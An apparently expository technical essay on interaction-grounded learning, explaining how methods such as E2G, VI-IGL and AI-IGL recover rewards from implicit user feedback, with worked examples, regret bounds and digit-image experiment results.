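A common way to break the symmetry is to assume that random actions usually fail. If the number-guessing device picks its three digits at random, one group of reactions will follow about a third of its guesses and the other about two thirds. A designer who knows that the user wants matches can tell the learner that the smaller group indicates success. This excludes the user who wants misses, for whom random guessing succeeds two thirds of the time. With two digits, each group would follow about half of the guesses, so the assumption could not identify which group indicates success.

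Xie and colleagues allow the baseline policy's reward to be either low or high, but the designer must know which. Under the reward-only assumption, a single reaction to an outcome known to be good would also be enough, provided that reactions to good and bad outcomes never overlap.

A false assumption about the baseline does more harm than making no assumption. Someone who likes seven songs out of ten reacts badly to only three. A music player that treats the rarer reaction as approval will learn to play the songs this person dislikes.

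When an interaction has several steps, the learner may need to know more than which group is good. Zhang and colleagues consider final states in which every action earns the same average reward, c. The reactions there do not vary with the action, so the learner gains nothing by comparing actions. If a fifth of the reactions are of one kind and four fifths of another, c could be 0.2 or 0.8. A learner that could instead reach a final state with a reward of 0.6 should do so if c is 0.2 but not if c is 0.8.

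Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows c. In their example, a chatbot is stuck and can only produce a generic "I don't know", and the designer sets c to 0. They need this assumption because they allow reactions to mean something different in each final state. If reactions meant the same thing in every final state, the learner could reuse a decoder from a state where the actions do differ.

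### Clustering the reactions first

Grouping similar reactions, assigning a reward to each group, and passing the result to an ordinary bandit algorithm can fail even with infinite data. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, and show that the approach can fail even in problems that their own method can solve.

The test problem uses images of handwritten digits. The agent sees an image, names the digit, and receives another image as feedback. In the basic version, the feedback is an image of a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. Clustering can solve this version because it separates the feedback into two groups. Random answers are right only one time in ten, so the smaller group must be the feedback for right answers.

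For the proof, Xie and colleagues construct ten environments, each numbered from 0 to 9 after the digit that marks a right answer. In environment 3, the agent sees an image of a 3 after a right answer and an image of one of the other nine digits, each equally likely, after a wrong one. The agent collects its data by answering at random, so it is right with probability 1/10.

| Feedback image | Probability in environment 3 | Probability in environment 7 |
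|---|---|---|
| A 3 | 1/10 (every right answer) | 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10 |
| A 7 | 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10 | 1/10 (every right answer) |
| Any other given digit | 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10 | 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10 |

The same calculation works for the other eight environments. In all ten, each digit makes up exactly a tenth of the feedback. A clustering program could sort the images perfectly into ten groups, but it couldn't identify which group marks a right answer. Knowing that random answers usually fail doesn't help, because all ten groups are equally rare.

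Since the program uses only the feedback, it must produce the same decoder for all ten environments. Suppose this decoder gives images of a 3 the lowest average score. In environment 3, right answers then score lower than wrong ones, and a bandit algorithm that perfectly maximizes the score will learn to avoid the right answer. Its policy has a value of 0, while the best policy has a value of 1. If the decoder gives every digit the same score, the scores give the bandit algorithm no information about which answers are right.

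This result concerns the order of the two steps and does not make the ten problems unsolvable. The feedback images by themselves have the same distribution in every environment, but the full records differ. When the agent sees a 4 and answers "4", the feedback is always a 3 in environment 3 and always a 7 in environment 7. A learner that relates the feedback to contexts and actions can use this difference. Clustering may still help simplify the feedback, as long as the learner compares the groups with what it did before assigning rewards to them.

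The same mistake is easy to make with real signals. Video of several viewers may cluster more clearly by person or by lighting than by approval, and more video would only make those clusters sharper.

### Three limits on what feedback may depend on

A workable method therefore needs two kinds of assumption. One limits what the feedback may depend on, which rules out cases like y = (x, a), and the other breaks the symmetry between good and bad. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* makes one of each. The first is that the feedback does not depend on the action once the context and the reward are given. The second is that, in every context, the average rewards of all K actions add up to less than K/2, while the best action's average reward is high enough to stand out. The number-guessing device meets the condition on the sum because one digit has a reward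 of 1 and the other two have 0, for a total below 3/2.

Researchers have used three different limits on dependence, and each suits a different kind of user and signal.

| Feedback may depend on | A case that fits | A case that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward only | One person has their own words of praise and complaint for a smart speaker, and uses them for everything it does | The speaker switches on a fan, and the microphone records the noise |
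| The reward and the action | All listeners dance to the dance tracks they like and hum along to the ballads they like | One listener hums when pleased, another when bored |
| The reward and the context | Each reader has a personal way of showing approval and uses it for every article | Readers spend longer on long articles, whether or not they like them |

The smart speaker example comes from the 2021 paper, in which Xie and colleagues also concede that brain signals often violate the reward-only assumption. An EEG recording resembles the one made just before it, so the feedback retains traces of the context. They point out that neuroscientists commonly estimate how a signal varies with known conditions, subtract that estimate, and analyse the remainder. This method needs care when the reward itself varies with those conditions. In the earlier example, subtracting each digit's average smile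 rate would also remove the difference that comes from the rewards.

The third limit comes from Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022). In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, they argue that people use content recommendation systems in different ways, and cite a finding that older users click more than three times as often as younger ones. This finding alone does not show that clicks mean different things to the two groups, since the older users may have liked more of what they saw.

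Maghakian and colleagues also mention that clickbait attracts clicks to poor articles and that reading time depends on an article's length. These effects are good reasons to distrust both signals as rewards, but they also violate the paper's own assumption. The article is the action in this setting, and a decoder ψ(x, y) receives only the user and the reaction, so it can learn that someone reads slowly but can't correct for the article's length.

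We can sometimes detect a false assumption about dependence from the records. If the feedback depends only on a reward of 0 or 1, every action must draw some mixture of the same two kinds of reaction. A user who always smiles after a 7, laughs after an 8 and yawns after a 9 would violate this assumption. But records consistent with the assumption do not prove it, and no records can distinguish the real reward from the one with 0 and 1 swapped.

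The more things the feedback may depend on, the more reward functions remain possible. Suppose again that the imagined digit and the shown digit fix the reward. If the feedback depends only on the reward, good and bad can only be swapped everywhere at once, which leaves two possibilities. If the feedback may also depend on the action, they can be swapped separately for each shown digit, which leaves 2³ = 8. This is why Xie and colleagues need outside knowledge about every action in their 2022 method. If the feedback may depend on the context instead of the action, good and bad can be swapped separately for each imagined digit, or for each user when the context includes the user's identity. A hundred users who each have their own way of giving feedback leave 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, so the symmetry-breaking assumption has to hold for each user. If the feedback may depend on the reward, the action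 and the context, good and bad can be swapped separately for each of the nine combinations of digits, and all 2⁹ = 512 reward functions are possible again.

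## Feedback that depends only on the reward

In the 2022 paper, Xie and colleagues call the premise that feedback depends only on the reward **full conditional independence**. If it holds and the reward is 0 or 1, a learner can use the records to narrow the reward down to two candidates, the real reward and the same reward with 0 and 1 swapped. In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed a score that a learner can compute without seeing any rewards. Their motivating example was a prosthetic arm that has to adapt to its user's control signals. A good policy paired with a correct decoder gets the highest score if the baseline policy does badly enough.

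### Comparing a policy with a bad one

The score uses a policy's decoded value, D(π, ψ), which is the average of ψ(y) when π chooses the actions. This would be the policy's value if the decoder were correct. Four steps connect it to the true value V(π).

1. Split the rounds by their latent reward. Policy π earns a reward of 1 in a share V(π) of the rounds, so D(π, ψ) = V(π) · [average of ψ(y) over π's good rounds] + (1 − V(π)) · [average of ψ(y) over π's bad rounds].
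2. Use conditional independence. People react to good outcomes in the same way whichever policy produced them, and likewise to bad ones. The two averages are therefore the same for every policy. Call them m₁ for good outcomes and m₀ for bad ones.
3. Rearrange the terms to get D(π, ψ) = m₀ + V(π) · (m₁ − m₀).
4. Subtract the decoded value of the baseline policy, which removes m₀.

With Δψ for the difference m₁ − m₀, the result is

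J(π, ψ) = D(π, ψ) − D(baseline, ψ) = [V(π) − V(baseline)] · Δψ

The learner can estimate the left side from its records. The right side contains the two things the designer cares about, which are how much better the policy is than the baseline and how well the decoder separates good outcomes from bad ones. Only step 2 needs conditional independence. If this assumption fails, a policy can raise its decoded value by steering towards rounds in which people smile for reasons unrelated to the reward.

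The subtraction in step 4 prevents a decoder from scoring well by returning 1 for every reaction. Such a decoder gives every policy, including the baseline, a perfect decoded value, so its score after the subtraction is 0.

Suppose there are ten possible answers, so that random guessing has a value of 0.1. A policy is right 80% of the time, and the decoder ψ returns 0.9 on average after a right answer and 0.2 after a wrong one. The score is (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.49. The reversed decoder, 1 − ψ, returns 0.1 on average after a right answer and 0.8 after a wrong one, so its score with the same policy is −0.49. With a policy that is always wrong, the score is −0.07 for the original decoder and 0.07 for the reversed one.

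| | Policy that is right 80% of the time | Policy that is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decoder | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| Reversed decoder | −0.49 | 0.07 |

The reversed decoder still gets a positive score when the policy is always wrong, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. But a policy can do at most 0.1 worse than random guessing and up to 0.9 better, so the correct pair of decoder and policy scores higher.

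The learner can get 0.49 from records without rewards, as an example with 1,000 rounds of random guessing shows. In about 100 of them, the agent gave the same answer as the new policy would have. Those rounds contain 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so their decoded rewards total 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.2 = 76. The other 900 rounds contain 20 right answers and 880 wrong ones, so their decoded rewards total 20 × 0.9 + 880 × 0.2 = 194. Importance weighting counts each matching round ten times for the new policy, and the baseline, which is subtracted, counts every round once. This gives matching rounds a net weight of 9 and the others a weight of −1, so the score is (9 × 76 − 194) / 1,000 = 0.49. The learner only needs to know which rounds match and what the decoder returns for each reaction.

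### When the mirror image wins

With two equally likely answers, random guessing has a value of 0.5. A perfect policy with the correct decoder scores (1 − 0.5) × 0.7 = 0.35, and a policy that is always wrong gets the same score with the reversed decoder, (0 − 0.5) × (−0.7) = 0.35. Because the scores are equal, no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

The method therefore needs an **identifiability condition**, which requires the best correct pair to score higher than the best reversed pair:

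[V(best) − V(baseline)] · Δ⁺ > [V(baseline) − V(worst)] · Δ⁻

Here "best" and "worst" refer to the policies the learner can choose from. Δ⁺ is the largest difference any available decoder achieves in the correct direction, and Δ⁻ is the largest in the wrong direction. If the reversal of every decoder is also available, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are equal and cancel. The condition then requires the baseline's value to be closer to the worst policy's value than to the best policy's.

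A low baseline alone doesn't guarantee this. If the best available policy in the ten-answer task is right only 15% of the time, it beats random guessing by 0.05, while a policy that always avoids the right answer falls short of random guessing by 0.1. The reversed pair then gets the higher score. Avoiding one digit in ten is easy even for a policy that recognises digits poorly, so the reversed pair is a greater risk when the policy class is weak. In this task, the best policy has to be right more than 20% of the time for the correct pair to score higher.

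When the condition holds, the score also works in the ten environments where clustering the reactions first must fail. In environment 3, a decoder that returns 1 for images of a 3 and 0 otherwise scores 0.9 with a perfect policy, while the reversed decoder scores at most 0.1. A decoder that treats images of a 7 as approval scores at most about 0.01, because wrong answers produce a 7 only one time in nine.

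### Exploring, fitting and exploiting

E2G, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, explores first and then exploits what it has learned. Its basic form has three steps:

1. For the first n rounds, choose actions uniformly at random and record each context, action and reaction.
2. Search for the policy and decoder that together have the highest estimated score J.
3. Use that policy in all remaining rounds.

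A short calculation shows how its regret depends on the problem. Suppose there are N combinations of policy and decoder to choose from. With n rounds of random data, the estimated scores of all the combinations are, with high probability, within about ε = √(K · log N / n) of the true ones, apart from a constant factor. The pair that looks best can then be at most 2ε worse than the pair that is best. If the decoder is not reversed, dividing by Δ⁺ turns this into a bound on the policy's reward:

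V(best) − V(learned) ≤ 2ε / Δ⁺

The learner may lose up to one unit of reward in each of the n exploration rounds and up to 2ε/Δ⁺ in each later round, so over T rounds its regret is at most about

n + 2T · √(K · log N / n) / Δ⁺

More exploration makes the first part larger and the second smaller. The best balance makes n grow as T^(2/3), and the regret is then proportional to

T^(2/3) · (K · log N)^(1/3) / (Δ⁺)^(2/3)

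When the number of rounds grows a thousandfold, total regret grows a hundredfold, so the average regret per round falls to a tenth. With eight times as many actions, regret doubles, because random exploration tries each action less often. Adding policies and decoders increases regret only slightly, because N appears only in a logarithm. Feedback that separates good and bad outcomes poorly has a larger effect. If Δ⁺ is half as large, the learner needs four times as many exploration rounds to guarantee an equally good policy.

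Regret grows with T to the power 2/3, rather than the 1/2 of the best contextual bandit algorithms, because the algorithm separates exploration from exploitation. A bandit algorithm that did the same would also have the exponent 2/3. The effect of the missing reward appears in Δ⁺ and in the number of decoders, which is included in N.

The bound requires enough exploration to make the error 2ε smaller than the gap between the best correct pair and the best reversed one. Otherwise, the learner may choose a reversed pair. The bound also requires step 2 to find the pair with the highest score, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

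### Training that ends in the wrong place

In practice, the policy and the decoder are neural networks, and training changes both in small steps that increase the score. Suppose that, before training, the policy is right 8% of the time, slightly less than random guessing, and the decoder is slightly reversed, with Δψ = −0.05. The score is (−0.02) × (−0.05) = 0.001. Training can then increase the score by making the policy worse or by reversing the decoder further, and each change increases the benefit of the other. Training ends with a policy that is always wrong and a score of 0.07.

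This is a local optimum, because every small change lowers the score. Getting from 0.07 to 0.49 would require both the policy's advantage over the baseline and Δψ to change sign, and the score would have to fall to zero or below on the way. More data would not help, because the starting values determine which solution training reaches.

One remedy is to restart the training several times from different random settings and keep the pair with the highest score. This needs no labels, since the score comes from the records. In the example, a single successful run is enough, because 0.49 is easy to tell from 0.07.

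The other remedy checks whether the decoder is reversed. If the baseline policy usually fails, a correct decoder should return mostly low values for the baseline's records. In the example, the average decoded value is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 for the correct decoder and 0.73 for the reversed one. If the average is above 0.5, the program replaces ψ with 1 − ψ and trains the policy again.

The check can go wrong with an indulgent user. Suppose a user says "thanks" after 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A decoder that returns 1 for "thanks" is correct, but its average for random guessing is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63, so the program would reverse it. Comparing the scores of the two solutions is safer here because J depends on the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, not on how high they are.

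### The digit-image experiment

Xie and colleagues tested the method on the basic digit task, where the feedback was an image of a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. They used 60,000 examples and averaged the results over 16 trials. A supervised learner was 90.62% accurate, a contextual bandit 85.58%, and their method 82.21%.

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the agent learned most of what it could without receiving a single reward. Replacing full labels with one reward per round lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and removing the reward lowered it by another 3.4. However, the test was favourable because the feedback was designed to depend only on the reward, every image showed the verdict correctly, and random guessing was wrong 90% of the time.

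Xie and colleagues also ran E2G online, where the answers the agent gives while learning count too. An agent that began with 60,000 random answers would get about 6,000 right, compared with about 49,000 if it had used the policy from the batch experiment. A user would notice the difference, so an online learner has to start using its policy much earlier than the batch procedure does.

### Measuring what the decoder leaves unexplained

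E2G relies on conditional independence but never checks whether its decoder is consistent with it. If the feedback depends only on the reward, a good decoded reward should account for the entire connection between the feedback and the context and action that preceded it. Hu and colleagues' method, VI-IGL (variational information-based interaction-grounded learning), trains its decoder to have this property.

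The method uses **mutual information**, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If r̂ is the decoded reward, drawn as 1 with probability ψ and as 0 otherwise, VI-IGL chooses the decoder that minimises

I(y; x, a | r̂) − β · I(x, a; r̂)

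The term I(y; x, a | r̂) measures how much information the feedback still gives about the context and action once the decoded reward is known. The term I(x, a; r̂) measures how much information the context and action give about the decoded reward. The designer chooses the weight β.

In the digit task, a random answer is right one time in ten, so the verdict is nearly always "wrong" and carries only 0.47 bits of information. A correct decoder leaves no dependence unexplained, and the context and action completely determine its output, so with β = 10 its total is 0 − 10 × 0.47 = −4.7. A decoder that always returns 1 explains none of the dependence, so its total is 0.47 − 0 = 0.47, which is much worse.

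The β term is there to limit how much the decoder fits random noise in the feedback. It favours decoded rewards that stay the same when the agent gives the same answer to the same image, even if the noise differs.

### A contest between networks

Mutual information between images is hard to calculate directly, so Hu and colleagues estimate it with two additional neural networks. The program draws five decoded rewards for each record and then swaps feedback between records with the same decoded reward. If the decoded reward explains the whole connection, the swapped records look like real ones. A network G learns to assign high numbers to real records and low numbers to swapped ones, and

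leftover dependence = 1 + the maximum over G of { average of G on real records − average of e^G on swapped records }

If the two kinds of record look the same, the best G returns 0 for every record. The formula then gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, as it should. It uses natural logarithms, so one bit equals about 0.69.

A second network, T, estimates the connection between the decoded reward and the context and action in the same way. Training adjusts the decoder to make G worse at distinguishing real records from swapped ones and T better at it. It alternates between improving the two estimates and improving the decoder. This is a min-max problem because G maximises the leftover dependence that the decoder minimises.

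VI-IGL trains the decoder first, then trains the policy with an ordinary contextual bandit method. This order avoids the clustering problem because the decoder's training accounts for the contexts and actions. But mutual information doesn't change when 0 and 1 are swapped, so ψ and 1 − ψ always score the same. Hu and colleagues therefore use the sign check from the 2021 paper and keep whichever decoder gives random guessing a decoded value below 0.5.

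The method has two main guarantees, both weaker than they may sound. One is that the learned decoder's objective is within a constant times 1/√n of the best achievable objective. This doesn't guarantee how much reward the resulting policy will earn, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the constant can be prohibitively large for deep networks.

The other guarantee assumes that full conditional independence holds and a suitable decoder exists. For decoders that see only the feedback, the best solution leaves no dependence unexplained for any β. For decoders that also see the context and action, the leftover dependence is at most β times one bit minus the information that the feedback carries about the reward, or β × (1 − information) in bits. In the digit task with β = 10, this bound is 10 × (1 − 0.47) = 5.3 bits, which is uninformative because the leftover dependence in that task can never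 exceed about 1.5 bits.

### Results with noisy feedback

Hu and colleagues repeated the digit task with 60,000 randomly answered examples and replaced some of the feedback images with other images. They tried four kinds of replacement:

- Independent noise: the letter "t" after a right answer and "f" after a wrong one.
- Action noise: the digit three above the agent's answer if it was right, or three below if it was wrong, counting in a circle from 9 back to 0.
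- Context noise: the same rule applied to the digit in the original image.
- Combined noise: the same rule applied to the sum of the two digits.

With clean feedback, the methods did about equally well, at 81.6% for VI-IGL and 82.2% for E2G. With noise, the difference was large.

| Noise | VI-IGL, 10% of images replaced | E2G, 10% replaced | VI-IGL, 30% replaced | E2G, 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
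| Independent | 71.0% | 25.0% | 57.8% | 16.8% |
| Action | 73.6% | 21.6% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| Context | 72.1% | 15.4% | 51.4% | 24.6% |
| Combined | 65.2% | 20.6% | 50.3% | 18.5% |

The results in the table varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 19 percentage points. Each average comes from 16 runs, so its standard error is about a quarter of that, and the advantage of VI-IGL is too large to be due to chance.

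The reason for E2G's collapse is less clear. Hu and colleagues argue that noise makes the reactions to right and wrong answers so similar that no decoder can separate them well, which violates the condition in the 2021 paper. But a simple decoder can still separate them. With 10% context noise, a decoder that returns 1 for an image of a 1 and 0 for anything else returns 1 after 91% of right answers, because 90% of the images are clean and a tenth of the replacements happen to show a 1. By the same reasoning, it returns 1 after only 1% of wrong answers, so the difference Δψ is still 0.90. With independent noise, the letters reveal the verdict as clearly as the digits did, and full conditional independence still holds.

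The best correct pair should therefore have remained far ahead of the alternatives. E2G's joint training more likely got stuck in poor local optima, although averages alone cannot prove this. If so, the results show that VI-IGL is easier to train on noisy feedback, and better training or more restarts might make the 2021 score work.

VI-IGL has training problems of its own. In theory, β does not affect the best feedback-only decoder when the feedback is clean. In the experiments, however, accuracy on clean feedback was 55.7% with β = 0, 81.6% with β = 10 and 72.7% with β = 20. With 30% noise, the advantage of β = 10 over β = 0 nearly disappeared for every kind of noise except action noise. Anyone applying the method to real users would have to choose β without being able to measure accuracy.

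Accuracy fell when the decoder also received the context and action, from 81.6% to 62.5% with clean feedback and from 71.0% to 42.0% with 10% independent noise. The extra inputs give the decoder more ways to satisfy the objective without finding the reward. Hu and colleagues also tried other measures of dependence, but none was best for every kind of noise. They list the large variation between runs as a limitation and suspect that it comes from training several networks together and from the networks' starting values.

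### Smart speakers

Zhang and colleagues point out that one user may react differently depending on the conversation, so even the smart-speaker user with fixed words of praise and complaint may not meet the premise. "Great" may be praise after the first request but is probably sarcasm after a third failed attempt.

If the feedback depends on the context as well as the reward, but not on the action, the derivation of the 2021 score still works within each context. The score becomes the average over contexts of

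[V(π in context x) − V(baseline in context x)] · Δψ(x)

As long as the difference Δψ(x) is positive everywhere, the policy that scores highest under this decoder is still the one that earns the most reward in each context. It therefore does little harm if a user is louder in the evening or more talkative at weekends. But if "great" is sarcastic in a fifth of the contexts, a decoder that always takes it as praise has a negative Δψ(x) there. The highest-scoring policy then picks actions that earn no reward in those contexts, so its average reward is at most 0.8.

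Traces of the action in the feedback are more dangerous. Suppose the speaker has ten actions, one of which switches on a noisy fan, and the decoder returns 1 whenever it detects the fan. A policy that always switches on the fan then scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, higher than the 0.49 scored by the policy and decoder that worked well.

### Brain signals and cleaning

Traces of the context in an EEG recording have only a limited effect on the 2021 score. Suppose the feedback always shows whether the imagined digit was odd or even, as well as whether the guess was right. A decoder that reads only "odd or even" gives every policy the same decoded value, because the contexts don't depend on the policy. Its score is therefore 0, so the learner gains nothing by choosing it.

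VI-IGL does worse in this example. "Odd or even" carries 1 bit, and the verdict on a random guess among ten digits only 0.47 bits. With β = 10, a decoder that reads "odd or even" has a total of 0.47 − 10 = −9.5, and one that reads the verdict has 1 − 4.7 = −3.7. The method minimises this total, so it selects the useless decoder. The noise experiments did not test for this, because they replaced at most three images in ten, whereas a trace in an EEG recording may be present in every round.

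EEG also separates good and bad outcomes much less clearly than images of digits do. The brain-signal decoder that Xu and colleagues trained with labels classified 70% of correct moves and 27% of wrong ones as correct, so its Δψ was 0.43. By the bound for E2G, a learner with such a decoder needs about five times as many exploration rounds as one with perfectly clear feedback. At one move every 1.5 seconds, a user would have to watch an agent act at random for 25 hours to complete even the 60,000 rounds of the digit experiment. A simpler task would need fewer rounds, but this approach is unlikely to take less time than labelled calibration, which took Xu and colleagues at most 15 minutes per game.

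To remove such traces, Xie and colleagues suggest regression, which neuroscientists use to subtract the estimated effects of known conditions. Regression can remove traces of the action without removing information about the reward if all actions succeed equally often when chosen at random. In the digit task, a random "7" is right about as often as a random "8". The average reactions to the two answers therefore differ only because of the traces, and subtracting each answer's average preserves the difference between reactions to right and wrong answers.

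Data from a smart speaker rarely has such balance, because people ask for some actions far more often than others. Regression would then also subtract real differences in reward, as in the smile-rate example. Regression also removes only additive effects, so it can't correct for a reaction that means approval after one action and disapproval after another.

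## Feedback that also contains the agent's action

When the number-guessing device shows an 8, the person sees it and then judges whether it is right. The same patch of cortex responds to the digit and to the judgement, so the second recording mixes the action with the reward. In 2022, Xie and colleagues proposed action-inclusive interaction-grounded learning (AI-IGL), a method that works however the feedback encodes the action, including the effects that regression cannot remove.

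AI-IGL relies on **context conditional independence**, which means that once the action and the latent reward are known, the context provides no further information about the feedback. Under this assumption, the second recording can reveal that the screen showed an 8 and that the 8 was wrong, but not which digit the person had imagined.

Like brain scanners, eye trackers can need this. Xie and colleagues also describe one that lets someone with motor neurone disease type by looking at keys, and that corrects its own calibration during use. The person's gaze responds to each correction and also shows whether they typed the key they wanted.

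### A useless policy with the highest score

A small example shows why the 2021 score fails here. There are ten contexts and ten actions, both numbered from 1 to 10, and an action is right if its number matches the context. The feedback is

y = (a + r) mod 10

so the agent receives the number of its action after a mistake and the next number after a success, with 10 counted as 0. A feedback of 4 means either that action 4 was wrong or that action 3 was right.

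The 2021 score is a policy's average decoded reward minus that of random guessing. The perfect policy always matches the context, so over many rounds its feedback takes each of the ten values equally often, as does the feedback from random guessing. A decoder that sees only the feedback therefore gives both the same average reward, and the perfect policy scores 0 with every such decoder.

A policy that always plays action 1 is right in one context out of ten, so its feedback is 1 in 90% of rounds and 2 in the other 10%. Paired with a decoder that returns 1 when y = 1 and 0 otherwise, the policy scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it is no better than guessing.

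Xie and colleagues report a score of 0.9 for this example, using a decoder that returns 1 when y = 2. Their calculation treats action 1 as right in every round. The correct score for that decoder is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, but their conclusion still holds because of the decoder for y = 1.

The score still fails to pick out the correct decoder when the decoder also sees the action. The correct decoder and the perfect policy score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A decoder that ignores the feedback and returns 1 whenever the agent plays action 1 also scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 when paired with the policy that always plays action 1. If the best available policy makes any mistakes, this useless pair scores higher than the correct decoder paired with that policy.

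### Comparing rounds with the same action

AI-IGL learns about each action separately. In every round where the device showed an 8, the second recording contains the trace of an 8, so any differences between the recordings from these rounds must come from the verdict or from noise.

For each action, the learner trains a reward predictor, f, which estimates from the context whether the action will turn out well, and a decoder, ψ, which estimates from the feedback whether it did. Neither function has labels to train on, but both estimate the same reward, so their estimates should agree.

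Agreement alone is too easy, because two functions that always return 0 agree perfectly. The learner therefore also makes shuffled pairs, each combining the context of one round with the feedback of another round that had the same action. It looks for functions that agree on the true pairs and disagree on the shuffled ones, by minimising

[average of (f − ψ)² over true pairs] − [average of (f − ψ)² over shuffled pairs]

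This is a form of contrastive learning, in which a program learns by telling real combinations of data from artificial ones.

Suppose the device showed an 8 in 300 rounds, and the person had imagined an 8 in 100 of them. The predictor f returns 1 if the first recording shows an imagined 8, and 0 otherwise. Four possible decoders give these results:

| The decoder returns 1 | True pairs | Shuffled pairs | Difference |
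|---|---|---|---|
| After a match | 0 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| Whenever the screen shows an 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| At random, in a third of the rounds | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| After a mismatch | 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The first decoder has the lowest difference, so the learner prefers it. Reading the trace of the 8 gains nothing.

### Why the reward is what remains

The table shows the result for one example, and Xie and colleagues prove it in general. Expanding the squares gives f², ψ² and −2fψ. Shuffling changes only which context goes with which feedback, so f² and ψ² have the same averages for true and shuffled pairs, and these terms cancel. This leaves −2 times the covariance of f and ψ, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. The learner therefore looks for a predictor and a decoder with the largest covariance.

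For the rest of the argument, we consider only the rounds in which the agent took one particular action, and split them by latent reward. Let ρ be the share of these rounds with a reward of 1. Let f₁ and f₀ be the predictor's averages over the rounds with reward 1 and reward 0, and let ψ₁ and ψ₀ be the decoder's.

1. By conditional independence, context and feedback are unrelated within the good rounds and within the bad ones. The average of f · ψ is therefore f₁ψ₁ in the good rounds and f₀ψ₀ in the bad ones, which makes ρ · f₁ψ₁ + (1 − ρ) · f₀ψ₀ overall.
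2. In the shuffled pairs, context and feedback are unrelated altogether, so the average of f · ψ is [ρf₁ + (1 − ρ)f₀] · [ρψ₁ + (1 − ρ)ψ₀].
3. Subtracting the second from the first gives

covariance = ρ(1 − ρ) · (f₁ − f₀) · (ψ₁ − ψ₀)

The learner cannot change ρ, which depends on the data, so it can only widen the two gaps. A gap is wide when the function separates good rounds from bad ones, so if a perfect decoder is available, the learner will find it or its exact reversal. Reversing both functions turns both gaps negative but leaves their product the same, so the mirror problem now occurs once for every action.

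The predictor f estimates from the context whether an action will succeed, but it can't serve as a policy because it doesn't reliably show which action is best. The covariance is largest when f returns 1 in every context where the action does better than its own average, and 0 elsewhere. In the same context, an action that succeeds 40% of the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time could therefore both get a 1. AI-IGL discards the predictor and keeps only the decoder.

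### Choosing a direction for every action

A single reversed decoder can more than halve the device's value. Suppose the decoders for 7 and 9 are correct and the one for 8 is reversed. When the person imagines a 7, showing either a 7 or an 8 gets a decoded reward of 1. When they imagine a 9, showing either a 9 or an 8 gets 1. When they imagine an 8, all three digits get 0. If the device breaks ties at random, it is right in 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3 of these rounds, and its value falls from 1 to 0.44. With two reversed decoders it falls to 0.11.

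AI-IGL therefore checks each decoder against a baseline policy. The full algorithm starts from a batch of rounds with uniformly random actions:

1. For each action, find the predictor and the decoder with the largest covariance.
2. For each action, average the decoded reward over the rounds in which the baseline policy would take that action. If the average is above 1/2, replace ψ with 1 − ψ.
3. Label every round with the decoded reward for its action.
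4. Give the labelled rounds to an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm, which returns a policy.

Step 2 requires the designer to know that the baseline usually fails with each action. If the designer knows instead that it usually succeeds with some action, the rule for that action is reversed. The baseline can be a different policy for each action. Random guessing works as the baseline for every action if no single action is right in more than half of the contexts. In the number-guessing task, 8 is the right guess a third of the time, which leaves a margin of 1/6 below one half.

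If the person imagines an 8 in 60% of rounds, showing an 8 at random succeeds more often than it fails. The program will then reverse a correct decoder for 8, the digit that matters most to this person.

Xie and colleagues suggest using the brain signals of a patient in a coma to find out whether the patient is happy, but this requirement limits that use. The signals would mix the question with the answer, which AI-IGL allows. But to tell which response means "happy", the designer would already have to know whether the patient is usually happy or usually unhappy when asked. The eye tracker is a better candidate, because most random corrections to its calibration will be wrong.

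AI-IGL also handles only rewards of 0 and 1. Three levels of reward could be assigned to three groups of reactions in six ways, and one baseline policy per action would not be enough to identify the correct assignment. Xie and colleagues leave this to later work.

### How much data the guarantee requires

Besides conditional independence and the baseline policies, the guarantee assumes **separability**, which has two parts. First, for every action, the class of available decoders must contain one that recovers the reward perfectly from the feedback, as well as that decoder's reversal. Second, for some available predictor, f₁ and f₀ must differ by at least Δ, in either direction.

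The first part allows rewards that involve chance, so it is weaker than it sounds. The person reacts after the outcome has occurred, so the reaction can reveal an outcome that nobody could have predicted. The first part does rule out reactions that overlap, such as those of a user who says "thanks" after right answers and also after many wrong ones.

The second part excludes actions whose success does not depend on the context. Suppose half of a music player's listeners like a song, and nothing in the context indicates which half. The predictor's gap is then zero, so every decoder has a covariance of zero and the learner has no basis for choosing one. The same happens with an action that always fails. Even if the feedback shows very clearly whether a listener liked the song, AI-IGL can detect this only through its connection with the context.

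Let n be the number of rounds, d the logarithm of the number of combinations of predictor and decoder, and η the smallest margin between 1/2 and the baseline's success rate with any action. With uniformly random data and a random baseline, the learner needs at least about

K³ · d / (η · Δ)²

rounds, apart from a constant factor, to get every decoder the right way round. Beyond that point, the learned policy's value falls short of the best by at most about

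(1/Δ) · √(K³ · d / n)

plus the error that the bandit algorithm would have made with true rewards. Halving the first error takes four times as many rounds. Halving Δ also quadruples the number of rounds for a given error. The margin η affects only the minimum.

The number of actions, K, has the largest effect. The number of rounds required for the same guarantee grows roughly as K³, so ten digits require about 37 times as many rounds as three, whereas the exploration needed for the 2021 method grows only in proportion to K. One factor of K arises because each action gets only 1/K of the rounds. The other two arise because the covariance is proportional to ρ(1 − ρ), which is roughly 1/K if each action is right in one context out of K, and detecting a signal K times smaller takes K² times as much data.

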